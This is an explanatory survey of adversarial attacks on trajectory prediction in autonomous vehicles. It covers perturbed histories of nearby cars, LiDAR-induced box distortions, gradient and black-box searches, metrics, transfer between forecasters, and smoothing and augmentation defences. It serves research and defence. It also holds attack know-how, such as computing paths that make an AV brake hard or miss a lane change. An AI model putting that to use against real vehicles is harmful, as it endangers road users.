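# Adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction in autonomous vehicles: perturbed histories, detection boxes and pedestrian collision avoidance

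## How a self-driving car forecasts motion, and what an attacker can change

Adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction are small, deliberate changes to the information a self-driving car uses to forecast how nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move. The car plans its path around those forecasts, so an attacker who can alter a forecast may change how the car drives without touching its controls. Researchers already knew that slight changes to an image could make a neural network misread a road sign. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to forecasts in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, asking how wrong a forecast could become if a nearby car strayed from its normal path by no more than a metre.

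### From sensor data to a plan

An autonomous vehicle (AV) records the scene with sensors, typically cameras and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that produces a cloud of 3D points. A trained detector turns each recording into detection boxes, one per object, each with a position, a size and a heading. Each box describes a single instant, so a tracker links the boxes over time into one path per object. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple tracker that extrapolates each known object at constant velocity, matches it to a new box within 2 m, and drops it after one second without a match.

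The result is the observed history: a short sequence of past positions for each road user, with the speeds and headings that follow from them. The forecaster, a trained model, takes these histories (often with a map) and outputs future positions. The planner then chooses the AV's own path and speed. In symbols close to those of Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, the chain is

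$$D \rightarrow B \rightarrow X \rightarrow \hat{Y} \rightarrow P$$

for LiDAR data, boxes, observed histories, forecasts and plan.

Most of what follows concerns the middle of that chain. If time 0 is the present, the observed history over $H$ steps is $X = (X^{-H+1}, \dots, X^0)$, the true future over $T$ steps is $Y = (Y^1, \dots, Y^T)$, and the forecast is $\hat{Y} = M(X)$, where $M$ is the forecaster. The notation follows *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, a survey by Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024). An attack replaces $X$ with $\tilde{X} = X + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation, and the road user whose history or box changes is the target agent. $H$ can be very small. On nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, Zhang and colleagues used four past positions, half a second apart, to predict twelve future ones. With so few points, one misplaced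 point can change the forecast a lot.

A car nearing a junction may turn or drive on, and a single forecast path cannot represent both. Most forecasters therefore output several possible futures, with a probability for each or as a set of equally likely samples. In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) drew 100 samples per scene from Trajectron++, a 2020 forecaster that appears throughout this literature.

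Some newer systems replace this chain of separate modules with an end-to-end planner, a network that learns perception and planning together and turns sensor data into a planned path. It may contain no explicit list of past positions, in which case an attacker would have to alter the sensor data instead.

### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can change a car's observed history most directly by driving the car differently. In the scenario of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker drives near the AV along a computed path, perhaps with software driving. The attacker doesn't have to break into the AV during the attack, but needs some access to its forecaster to compute the path. The attacker must also guess how the surrounding traffic will move over the next few seconds, because the forecaster takes that traffic as input too. Lou and colleagues object that a real car can hardly follow a precomputed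 path so exactly, and that the computation assumes a particular speed for the AV.

Their own attack leaves the target car parked and places objects near it. The objects add LiDAR points that distort the car's detection boxes, so the stationary car appears to have a history of movement. The attacker needs access to the roadside and, in their threat model, full knowledge of the detector, tracker and forecaster, but doesn't need live data from the AV. That level of knowledge is plausible for open-source driving software but is a much stronger assumption for a commercial system.

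Most experiments skip the physical step and edit the recorded coordinates in a dataset. Doing this on a running AV would require write access to the data passed from tracker to forecaster, and an intruder with that access could presumably do more harm by simpler means. Edited coordinates make more sense as a stand-in for a driven path or a distorted box, but only to the extent that a real car or sensor error could produce them. They can also help find rare failures. In a simulator, Sadeghi and colleagues shifted and rotated perceived cars, or temporarily deleted them, to search for errors that would barely change a standard detector score. They found such errors for two planners, and the errors caused both to break driving rules. The harmful errors were isolated in the space of possible inputs, which suggests that ordinary noise would rarely produce them.

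An attacker can also interfere with the map and the camera image. Attacks on the map alter its encoding slightly and need access to the map data that the AV loads. Attacks on the camera image matter most for end-to-end planners. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, degraded the driving of several such planners with image changes too subtle for a person to notice. An attacker would have to introduce these changes through something in the camera's view or through the AV's data links. The method also uses gradients from the network's Transformer backbone, but not from the modules after it.

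### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including its gradients, which show how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, divide black-box attacks further. Some use the model's numerical scores, while decision-based attacks use only its final decision. A third route is transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a model they have and uses it against a different model, the target, that they lack access to.

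A decision-based attack needs a discrete output, such as an image classifier's "stop sign", but a forecaster outputs coordinates, so the attacker must first turn them into a yes-or-no test. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses, for instance, a test of whether the forecast has moved more than 2 m sideways from the true future. The search starts from a heavily altered history that passes the test. It then alternates steps around the original history with steps towards it, keeping only those that still pass. The result is a history close to the original that still misleads the forecaster. With 1,000 queries per scene, the attack produced false manoeuvres in 41 to 81% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

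The attack needs less information than earlier attacks, but perhaps more than the phrase "yes or no" implies. In the experiments, a program computed that answer from the forecast and the recorded future. Someone watching a real AV from outside has neither, and the nearest equivalent would be watching whether it brakes.

Keeping the model's parameters secret is weak protection. Zhang and colleagues compared their gradient-based attack with a black-box one, in which ten candidate perturbations move within the permitted range towards the best found so far. On one dataset, the two attacks increased the forecast error by similar amounts. The perturbation has only a few coordinates, so a search without gradients can cover them.

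### Measuring the error

The two standard measures are average displacement error (ADE), the distance between forecast and true positions averaged over the forecast horizon, and final displacement error (FDE), the distance at its end:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^t - y^t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}^T - y^T \rVert$$

where $y^t$ and $\hat{y}^t$ are the true and forecast positions of one road user at step $t$.

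A simple forecaster takes a position every 0.5 s, calculates velocity from the last two, and projects the path forward at that velocity. If the target agent drives straight ahead at a steady speed, the forecast is exact without interference. If an attacker shifts the agent's last observed position 0.2 m to the left, the forecaster calculates a false sideways speed of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 m/s. The forecast path starts 0.2 m off and drifts another 0.4 m every second, so it is 1.4 m too far left after 3 s. If the attacker also shifts the previous position 0.2 m to the right, the false sideways speed doubles to 0.8 m/s.

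| Time ahead | Error, last position moved | Error, last two moved in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 2.0 s | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |
| 2.5 s | 1.2 m | 2.2 m |
| 3.0 s (FDE) | 1.4 m | 2.6 m |
| Average (ADE) | 0.9 m | 1.6 m |

Moving each observed position by no more than 0.2 m can produce a final error up to thirteen times as large. Neural forecasters are far more complex, but those of 2022 were not obviously more robust. When Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of at most 0.2 m on a dataset with the same 3 s horizon, their three models' forecasts shifted sideways by 1.31 m on average.

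There is more than one way to compute these numbers when a forecaster outputs several futures. Schumann and colleagues average the error over all samples, while Zhang and colleagues score only the most probable future. Benchmarks often use minimum ADE, which, as the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains, counts only the future closest to the truth. Suppose a forecaster outputs two equally likely futures, one exact and one wrong by 4 m on average. Its minimum ADE is zero and its mean ADE is 2 m. Minimum ADE can therefore miss a false future that would make a planner brake. Because papers compute ADE differently, their figures are often not comparable.

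### Perturbation limits and projected gradient descent

An attacker who could move positions anywhere could produce any error, so attacks work within a perturbation limit, the largest change they may make to any input. The usual limits are based on how much room a car has in its lane. Zhang and colleagues allowed 1 m per position, because a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 1 m to spare on each side. Schumann and colleagues assumed a 3.5 m lane and arrived at 0.9 m. A 1 m shift keeps the car in its lane but is a visible swerve, so results at 0.2 m or 0.25 m are more informative about subtle attacks. DTP-Attack sets no limit in advance but makes the change as small as it can while keeping the forecast wrong.

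The standard white-box method for finding a harmful change within the limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats two operations:

$$\hat{\delta}^{\,m-1} = \delta^{m-1} - \alpha \nabla_{\delta} \mathcal{L}, \qquad \delta^{m} = \arg\min_{v \in C} \lVert v - \hat{\delta}^{\,m-1} \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that falls as the forecast gets worse (such as the negative of the ADE), $\alpha$ is the step size and $C$ is the set of permitted changes. The first operation takes a small step that worsens the forecast, and the second moves the result to the nearest permitted change. For the second operation, Zhang and colleagues instead shrink the whole perturbation until it satisfies every limit, including those on speed and acceleration.

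The constant-velocity forecaster gives a simple example of how an attack uses the gradient. Its forecast at 3 s is $\hat{y}^6 = x^0 + 6(x^0 - x^{-1}) = 7x^0 - 6x^{-1}$, so the gradient is 7 for the last position and −6 for the one before. The attack should therefore push the two positions in opposite directions until each reaches its limit. With a limit of 0.2 m, this moves the forecast by 7 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.6 m, as listed in the table. For a neural forecaster, the gradient changes as the positions change, so PGD takes many small steps (up to 100 in both of these papers). PGD may still miss the most damaging change, so a failed attack does not prove that a forecaster is safe.

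### Two kinds of dangerous error

ADE and FDE measure the size of a forecast error but not its direction. A forecast that puts the neighbouring car 1.4 m closer to the AV scores the same as one that puts it 1.4 m further away. When Lou and colleagues placed objects at random around a parked car, their test AV forecast that the parked car would move away from the AV's path, so the error posed no threat. When they placed the objects at chosen positions, the forecast crossed the AV's path and the planner braked suddenly.

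That second outcome is a false positive, in which the AV forecasts a conflict that will not happen. The AV usually brakes needlessly, and the danger is mostly that traffic behind will hit it. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, recall that early AVs drove so cautiously that other drivers rear-ended them. In a false negative, the AV misses a conflict that will happen. The 2025 attack by Schumann and colleagues aims at this error in a scene where a car turns left across the path of an oncoming AV. They chose the moment when the AV could only just stop before the junction, so a wrong forecast leaves almost no room to recover. They consider false negatives far more dangerous than false positives. That seems right for a single encounter, although an attacker who wants a false negative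 must also be willing to be in the crash.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Whether a wrong forecast leads to harm depends on what the AV does next, which many experiments don't test. In an open-loop test, the recorded scene plays on regardless of the AV's choices. If a forecast path crosses the AV's path, the result is a predicted collision, one that occurs only in forecasts or plans. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the AV's plan step by step and the scene responds. Small errors can then compound as the AV drifts into situations it would otherwise have avoided. They can also fade, because the AV makes a new forecast at every step, and one bad forecast may matter little if the next is sound. *AdvDO* (2022) was an early attack tested in both settings, on two planners. The results depended on the planner, and no attack could push the rule-based one off the drivable area.

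Displacement errors are a poor guide to closed-loop driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven end-to-end planners and found no significant correlation between open-loop error and closed-loop driving score (Spearman's ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relation. However, in simulator tests reported in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), one model's plans were closer to the human driver's path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in completed episodes (2.0 m).

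Both results concern the AV's own planned path. The evidence here on forecasts of other road users is older. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that forecast accuracy on fixed data does not fully reflect how well a car drives when it uses the forecasts.

In the best-known case from 2022, Zhang and colleagues altered the path of a car beside the AV by at most 0.5 m, which made the AV forecast a lane change. They calculated from the AV's planning logic that it would brake at 12 m/s². This is more than 1 g and at or slightly beyond what an ordinary car's tyres can deliver, so the figure is better read as the braking the planner would command than as a measured stop. They also reproduced the attack in a simulator on Baidu Apollo 6.0, an open-source driving system.

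## Shifting the observed path of a nearby car

The path behind the false lane change came from Zhang and colleagues' general method for computing harmful paths. Later attacks on observed histories mostly keep that method's set-up and change either the rules for what counts as a drivable path or how much the attacker has to know.

### Computing a harmful path

Because ADE ignores direction, Zhang and colleagues also measure the error towards a chosen side. In the notation used above, the directional deviation is

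$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{y}^t - y^t)^{\top} r^t$$

where $r^t$ is a unit vector pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the car's true direction of travel. In the constant-velocity example, moving the last position 0.2 m to the left pushed the whole forecast to the left. The left deviation there equals the ADE, 0.9 m, and the right deviation is −0.9 m. Each attack maximises one of six quantities: ADE, FDE, or the deviation in one of the four directions.

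Zhang and colleagues treat an average deviation above 1.85 m, half a lane width, as likely to change the AV's decisions. If the error grows steadily over six forecast steps, an average of 1.85 m corresponds to an error of about 3.2 m at the last step, which is most of a lane's width.

The 1 m limit on each position would still allow a car to zigzag wildly within its lane. So the perturbed path must also respect bounds on speed, on acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and on the rate of change of each acceleration (jerk). For each quantity, Zhang and colleagues take the mean and standard deviation over the test dataset and allow values within three standard deviations of the mean. The check includes three unaltered positions before and after the perturbed stretch, so that the path cannot jump where the two meet. Zhang and colleagues list these maxima:

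| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration along / across (m/s²) | Jerk along / across (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape (city) | 21.1 | 9.9 / 1.9 | 16.8 / 3.2 |
| NGSIM (highway) | 20.8 | 1.5 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 0.9 |
| nuScenes (city) | 17.2 | 2.6 / 0.9 | 3.9 / 1.1 |

The Apolloscape bound of 9.9 m/s² is about 1 g, roughly an emergency stop, so on that dataset the rule excludes very little braking. Noise in the recorded positions may partly explain the high bound, since calculating acceleration from positions amplifies the noise. *AdvDO* similarly objects that dataset statistics are too coarse to guarantee a realistic path, and perturbs acceleration and curvature instead of positions.

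When a perturbation $\delta$ breaks any rule, the attack shrinks it by the largest factor that restores them all:

$$\max\, \theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad X + \theta\delta \text{ satisfies every limit}, \quad 0 \le \theta \le 1$$

In the constant-velocity example, the last two positions are half a second apart, and moving them 0.2 m in opposite directions requires a sideways acceleration of (0.2 + 2 × 0.2) / 0.5² = 2.4 m/s². The nuScenes bound is 0.936 m/s², so θ can be at most 0.39. This reduces the shifts to 8 cm and the forecast error after 3 s from 2.6 m to 1.0 m. The jerk bound would reduce the shifts further.

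The white-box search is projected gradient descent from a random start. The black-box search, with its ten candidates (the particles), is particle swarm optimisation. In the standard form of the method, with the settings used here, each round updates particle $i$ as follows:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + 0.5\,\rho_1 (p_i - \delta_i) + 0.3\,\rho_2 (g - \delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + v_i$$

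Here $v_i$ is the particle's velocity, $p_i$ is the best perturbation it has found, $g$ is the best that any particle has found, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. With ten particles and 100 rounds, the search needs about 1,000 evaluations. The gradient-based search caused similar errors with smaller perturbations, because the gradient steers it away from changes that don't increase the error.

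### How far the forecasts moved

Zhang and colleagues attacked three forecasters that were current in 2022. FQA uses only positions, GRIP++ adds headings, and Trajectron++ adds vehicle dynamics and, where available, a map. They trained each forecaster on all three datasets and tested it on 100 random scenes from each. The white-box attack on a single forecast raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%, averaged over all combinations. In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 m.

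The averages hide a large spread. These are the ADE values in metres, before and after the attack:

| Forecaster | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The increase in prediction error ranges from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. Percentages look largest where the forecaster was already accurate, so the increase in metres, which ranges from 1.6 m to 7.3 m, is a better guide.

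The 62.2% figure also appears to combine sideways and lengthwise deviations, which averaged 2.03 m and 3.84 m. A sideways error of 1.85 m, half a lane width, can put the forecast car in another lane, but a lengthwise error of that size only makes the car about 0.2 s early or late at 10 m/s. Every error here is also measured from the recorded future, which Schumann and colleagues argue the car may no longer be able to reach from its altered path.

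The closer analysis uses only Apolloscape, the dataset with the loosest bounds on acceleration. The attack on a single forecast raised ADE by 239% and FDE by 206%, and 53.6% of deviations exceeded 1.85 m. Since a single bad forecast may have little effect, Zhang and colleagues also computed paths that had to mislead every forecast over 3 s. The increases fell to 142% for ADE and 127% for FDE, the average sideways deviation fell from 2.49 m to 0.95 m, and only 22% of deviations exceeded 1.85 m. Misleading every forecast is harder because consecutive histories overlap, so a position chosen to mislead one forecast remains in the history used for the next, where a different position might have worked better.

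Tightening the limit from 1 m to 0.2 m weakened the attack on a single forecast by a similar amount. At 0.2 m, ADE rose by 86% and FDE by 80%, and 27% of deviations exceeded 1.85 m. The paper reports the two restrictions separately, but a subtle attack in traffic would be under both at once, so its effect would presumably be smaller than in either result.

The attacker has to guess how the surrounding traffic will move, but this weakens the attack only slightly. In 75 Apolloscape scenes, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true motion of the other road users with GRIP++ forecasts, and the attack kept 95% of its effect. Removing half or all of the other road users from the scene also made little difference. The forecast of a car depends mostly on that car's own history, which the attacker controls.

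### Why accuracy did not bring robustness

Without an attack, Trajectron++ was clearly the most accurate forecaster on Apolloscape and NGSIM. Under attack, FQA had the lowest error on both. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the inputs each forecaster uses. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect. Trajectron++ also uses speeds and other quantities derived from the whole history, so a change to any position can affect its forecast.

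This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing inputs one at a time. The constant-velocity forecaster shows that relying on the last two positions does not in itself protect against attack. FQA may be robust partly because it is crude. It mostly extends the car's latest direction of travel and has large errors on curves. An attacker would find it hard to make such a forecaster predict a turn, since it rarely predicts turns at all.

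In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) computed smoother adversarial paths and again found Trajectron++ more sensitive than GRIP++. On Apolloscape, ADE rose from 1.00 m to 4.28 m for Trajectron++ and from 1.66 m to 3.93 m for GRIP++. A more complex architecture does not seem to help much either. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a single gradient step added about 1.0 to 1.5 m to ADE, and a transformer degraded about as much as a simple feed-forward network.

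Maps helped, but less clearly than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They argue that the attacker's driving cannot change the map, so a forecaster that uses the map relies less on the altered positions. They report that adding the map to Trajectron++ cut ADE by 22% on normal histories and 31% on attacked ones, but the values in their results table imply cuts of 49% and 22%. By those values, the attack added more error with the map (4.1 m) than without it (3.4 m). The forecaster with the map was still more accurate under attack because its error on normal histories was much smaller.

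*DTP-Attack* provides better evidence that maps help. On nuScenes, Li and colleagues faked a manoeuvre in 78% of cases against Trajectron++ without a map and in 41% with one. The target forecast deviation was fixed and the same for both versions, so a lower starting error doesn't distort this comparison as it does percentage changes in error.

### Perturbations computed on another forecaster

An attacker without access to the AV's forecaster could compute the perturbation on a different one and hope that it transfers. To score this, Zhang and colleagues divided the error on the forecaster under test by the error on the forecaster used for the computation, and averaged the ratio over their six measures. On the forecaster it was computed for, a perturbation scores 100% by definition. The other Apolloscape results are:

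| Tested on | Computed on FQA | Computed on GRIP++ | Computed on Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | – | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | – | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | – |

About 90% of transferred perturbations made the forecast worse, but often only slightly. Trajectron++ makes some errors even without an attack, so a perturbation that had no effect on it would still score around 7% by this measure. Its scores of 15 to 17% therefore show weak transfer. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because Trajectron++ uses additional inputs, which a perturbation tuned only to positions does not control. If so, the inputs that expose Trajectron++ to attackers with access to the model would also protect it from attacks developed without that access.

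*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) tested four more recent forecasters, ADAPT, FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer, on recordings of German roundabouts. Wayformer was the most accurate without an attack, with a minimum ADE over six futures of 1.36 m. Perturbations of at most 0.25 m computed on Wayformer itself raised this error to 10.18 m. Strangely, perturbations computed on ADAPT or AutoBot raised it about as much, to 10.21 m and 10.19 m. Increasing the limit to 1 m barely changed any of these three errors. FJMP's code did not allow the gradient computation, so no perturbation was computed on it, but perturbations computed on the other models still raised its error from 2.0 m to about 12.6 m.

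The paper concludes that an attacker might not need access to the AV's own forecaster. That may be right, but the results are odd for an attack. If carefully chosen perturbations caused the damage, the damage should depend on which forecaster they were computed for, and a limit four times as large should make it worse. It seems at least as likely that something common to all the altered histories was responsible. One candidate is smoothing, which the attack applies to each path and which the paper suggests as the reason ADAPT sometimes became slightly more accurate on altered histories. Running the same processing without perturbations would distinguish between the two explanations.

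Only ADAPT, of the four forecasters, behaved as expected. Perturbations computed on ADAPT raised its error from 1.74 m to 1.82 m at the 0.25 m limit and to 2.32 m at 1 m, while those computed on other forecasters had almost no effect on it. So large failures are not inevitable in newer forecasters, though the reason for ADAPT's robustness is unclear.

### From a false lane change to hard braking

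Zhang and colleagues follow the false lane change further towards actual driving than any of their other cases. The attacker's car travels alongside the AV, and GRIP++ forecasts its path with an average sideways error of 0.18 m. The attacker then drives a path that stays within 0.5 m of the original and is computed to push every forecast over 3 s to the left, towards the AV's lane. The average deviation to the left becomes 1.27 m.

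This error is below the 1.85 m mark but is still enough to make the AV brake. If the error grows steadily, the last forecast position is about 2.2 m too far left, and a car in the middle of its lane crosses the line after moving 1 m sideways. In the first three forecasts, the predicted path crosses the AV's own, although the attacker's car never leaves its lane. The AV's planning logic then requires a stop before the crossing point, so the AV brakes at 12 m/s².

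The simulator test on Baidu Apollo 6.0 adds some support. Apollo's forecaster uses 2 s of history at ten positions per second, far denser than the histories in the datasets. It too predicted a lane change that was not happening, and the simulated AV braked. The attack can therefore work on a complete driving system, but a single constructed scene is not enough to estimate how often it would.

Two further cases in the paper's supplement show other kinds of harm. In one, the attacker's car is moving into the AV's lane, but its altered path makes GRIP++ predict that it will continue straight. Because of this false negative, the AV detects the lane change 2.5 s later than it otherwise would and loses most of the time it had to react. In the other, a car about 10 m ahead of the AV varies its speed slightly. The average backward deviation rises from 0.22 m to 2.99 m, so the car appears to be braking,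 and the AV slows down to avoid a collision that would not have happened.

### The cost of smoothing and noisy training data

Zhang and colleagues based their mitigations on the observation that adversarial paths change acceleration unusually often. One mitigation, data augmentation, adds random perturbations within the same limits to half of the paths during training. Another, smoothing, replaces each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This mostly cancels small alternating shifts to left and right, but leaves a slow drift in place. They tested both on Apolloscape, against an attacker who took the mitigation into account.

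Augmentation worked best on Trajectron++, where it reduced the error under attack by 24%, and smoothing worked best on FQA. Using both during training reduced the error under attack by 26% on average but raised the error on normal histories by 11%, so the AV would predict the paths of ordinary cars less accurately. The gain is modest, because an attack that multiplies ADE by about 3.4 would still multiply it by roughly 2.5 after a 26% reduction.

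Smoothing can also be added to a trained forecaster. Smoothing every history cut the error under attack by 13% but raised the normal error by 28%, because the forecaster had not been trained on smoothed paths. To limit this increase, Zhang and colleagues smoothed only histories whose acceleration varied more than a set threshold. This detector flagged 88% of adversarial paths and 27% of normal ones. The error under attack then fell by 12%, and the normal error rose by 6%. Attacks would be very rare on real roads, so nearly every alarm from such a detector would be false.

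In the false lane change, mitigation reduced the left deviation from 1.27 m to 0.91 m and the required braking from 12 to 6 m/s². The AV would still brake hard, but within a car's limits. The paper's project page, *Prediction-ADV*, identifies the method as data augmentation. Smoothing also worked in the fake-braking case, where the attack depended on fluctuating speed. Neither method helped with the hidden lane change, where the AV failed to see a real danger, because the adversarial path was already smooth. Later defences, including randomized smoothing, work differently.

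### Choosing the false forecast

Pushing a forecast as far as possible to the left does not give the attacker control over where it ends up. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, let the attacker specify the entire false forecast. Their white-box method, TA4TP, minimises the weighted distance between the forecast $\hat{y}^t$ and the path $z^t$ that the attacker wants the AV to expect:

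$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \lVert \hat{y}^t - z^t \rVert, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1$$

The weights $w_t$ increase over time, because the attacker usually cares more about where the car seems to end up than how it gets there. The limits are the same as those of Zhang and colleagues, but each position has its own scaling factor, so one position that exceeds a limit doesn't force the whole perturbation to shrink.

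Over 100 scenes per dataset, the attacker's chosen paths were 0.9 to 2.7 m from the true future on average, and the forecasts came within 0.03 to 0.28 m of those paths. However, without looser physical limits, the method could not produce a forecast of the car moving far faster than it had been.

Computing each path took 13 to 19 s for GRIP++ and 145 to 162 s for Trajectron++, too long for an attacker already driving beside the AV. Reducing the search from 100 steps to 10 cut the time to between 4 and 39 s and still gave forecasts within 0.08 to 0.36 m of the chosen path. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare a library of paths in advance, although a stored path would work only if the scene on the road resembled the one it was computed for. Computers have become faster since 2022, so the exact times matter less than the attacker's need for the complete model.

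Tan and colleagues also tested random noise, moving each position by up to 2% of the average distance between consecutive positions, which is up to 10 cm for a car at 10 m/s recorded every half second. As expected, the noise did not produce the attacker's chosen forecast. But it raised the average error of Trajectron++ on unattacked nuScenes scenes from 0.45 m to 3.71 m, a surprisingly large increase for so little noise. If this result is right, ordinary tracking errors are a problem even without an attack. The 0.45 m error is also far below the 5.31 m that Zhang and colleagues found for the same forecaster and dataset. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, so I would not rely on either for the absolute size of the errors.

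### A search that needs only yes or no

DTP-Attack gives the attacker much less to work with than TA4TP: only the answer to its yes-or-no test, $c(\tilde{X})$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Besides the 2 m threshold for sideways deviations, Li and colleagues use one of 3 m for the lengthwise deviations that fake braking or acceleration. The attack looks for the altered history closest to the original that still passes:

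$$\min_{\tilde{X}} \lVert \tilde{X} - X \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(\tilde{X}) = 1$$

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced this method for image recognition as the Boundary Attack. The histories that pass the test form a region, and the attack moves along its edge in the alternating steps described earlier. A sideways step keeps the distance to the original history about the same, and a forward step reduces it. When a step leads out of the region, the attack tries a smaller one.

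The constant-velocity forecaster shows why both kinds of step are necessary. Suppose the attacker moves the last position a metres to the left and the one before it b metres to the right. The average left deviation over six steps is then 4.5a + 3.5b, so the edge of the region is the line 4.5a + 3.5b = 2. The search starts at a = 0 and b = 2, which passes easily. Moving straight back towards the original history, it reaches the edge at b = 0.57 and can get no closer that way. Sideways steps then take it along the edge to a = 0.28 and b = 0.22. This reduces the size of the perturbation, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, from 0.57 m to 0.35 m, while the average deviation stays at 2 m.

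Neural forecasters have a curved decision boundary, and the search along it takes longer. In one Apolloscape example against Trajectron++, the measured perturbation started at 9.48, dropped to 1.20 after 24 queries and reached 0.29 after 2,007. Most of the improvement generally came within the first 300 queries. With up to 1,000 queries per scene, Li and colleagues faked manoeuvres in 76 to 81% of cases against forecasters that didn't use a map, and in 41% against Trajectron++ with a map.

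They describe the perturbations as below 0.45 m, but this number is a mean squared error. If it is really in square metres, the typical shift is its square root, up to 0.67 m. It is also an average over positions, with no limit on any single position, so the largest shift may be considerably bigger. The attack is therefore not obviously subtler than one with a 0.5 m limit.

When the attack aimed only for a large error, ADE increased by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. These factors depend heavily on the thresholds that Li and colleagues chose, because the search looks for the smallest perturbation that pushes the error past the threshold, and the error therefore tends to end up just above it. The factor of 4.2 comes from Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, where the normal ADE was 1.00 m, the threshold 3.5 m and the ADE under attack 4.23 m. A higher threshold would have given a higher factor but required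 a larger perturbation. On nuScenes with the map, the average ADE reached only 4.05 m against a threshold of 7.5 m, so the attack evidently failed to reach the threshold in many of those scenes.

### Whether a close path is a drivable one

DTP-Attack places no physical limits on the path during the search. The constant-velocity example suggests that a path can be close to a real one and still be unrealistic, contrary to what Li and colleagues argue. Its closest adversarial history has the car 0.22 m to the right at one moment and 0.28 m to the left half a second later, which requires a sideways acceleration of about 3 m/s². This exceeds the bounds of Zhang and colleagues on all three datasets. If the positions were a tenth of a second apart, as in Apollo, the same shifts would require about 70 m/s², or 7 g, which no car can achieve.

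The published success rates include a check of this kind. An attack counts as successful only if the forecast passes the test and the path also satisfies a vehicle model, which Li and colleagues take from *SA-Attack*. In every setting, the average deviation ended slightly above the 2 m or 3 m threshold, so most searches seem to have misled the forecaster. If so, many of the failures, which made up 19% to 59% of cases, were probably paths that a car could not drive. Keeping the altered path close to the original helps make it drivable, but the check is still needed.

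Loose explicit limits don't fully solve the problem either. Yin and colleagues, who regard 6 m/s² as the usual maximum acceleration for an ordinary car, re-ran the search of Zhang and colleagues and found that about 10% of its paths required more.

### Getting an answer from a moving car

Brendel and colleagues assumed that the attacker can submit any input and see the model's decision, and they named autonomous cars as an application. This assumption is realistic for an online image classifier, which returns an answer to every upload, but much less so for an AV in traffic, where the attacker would have to perform a real manoeuvre beside the AV for each query to the forecaster.

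An observed history in these datasets covers 1.5 to 2.5 s. At 2.5 s each, a thousand queries would take over 40 minutes of uninterrupted driving, and the surrounding traffic would have to be the same every time. The walk also has to begin with a heavily altered path, so the attacker's driving beside the AV would be conspicuous from the first query. In the Apolloscape example, the starting perturbation corresponds to a typical shift of 3 m if the reported figure is a squared error, and more if it isn't.

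An outside attacker also can't tell whether an input passes the test, because they see neither the forecast nor the future it is compared with. The boundary walk could instead use a visible criterion, such as whether the AV brakes, as long as the attacker can find one input that meets it. But braking is a poor signal, because the AV may brake for a pedestrian or a traffic light, and may not brake at all if the false forecast points away from its path. The search also needs the same history to produce the same result each time, which isn't guaranteed in changing traffic.

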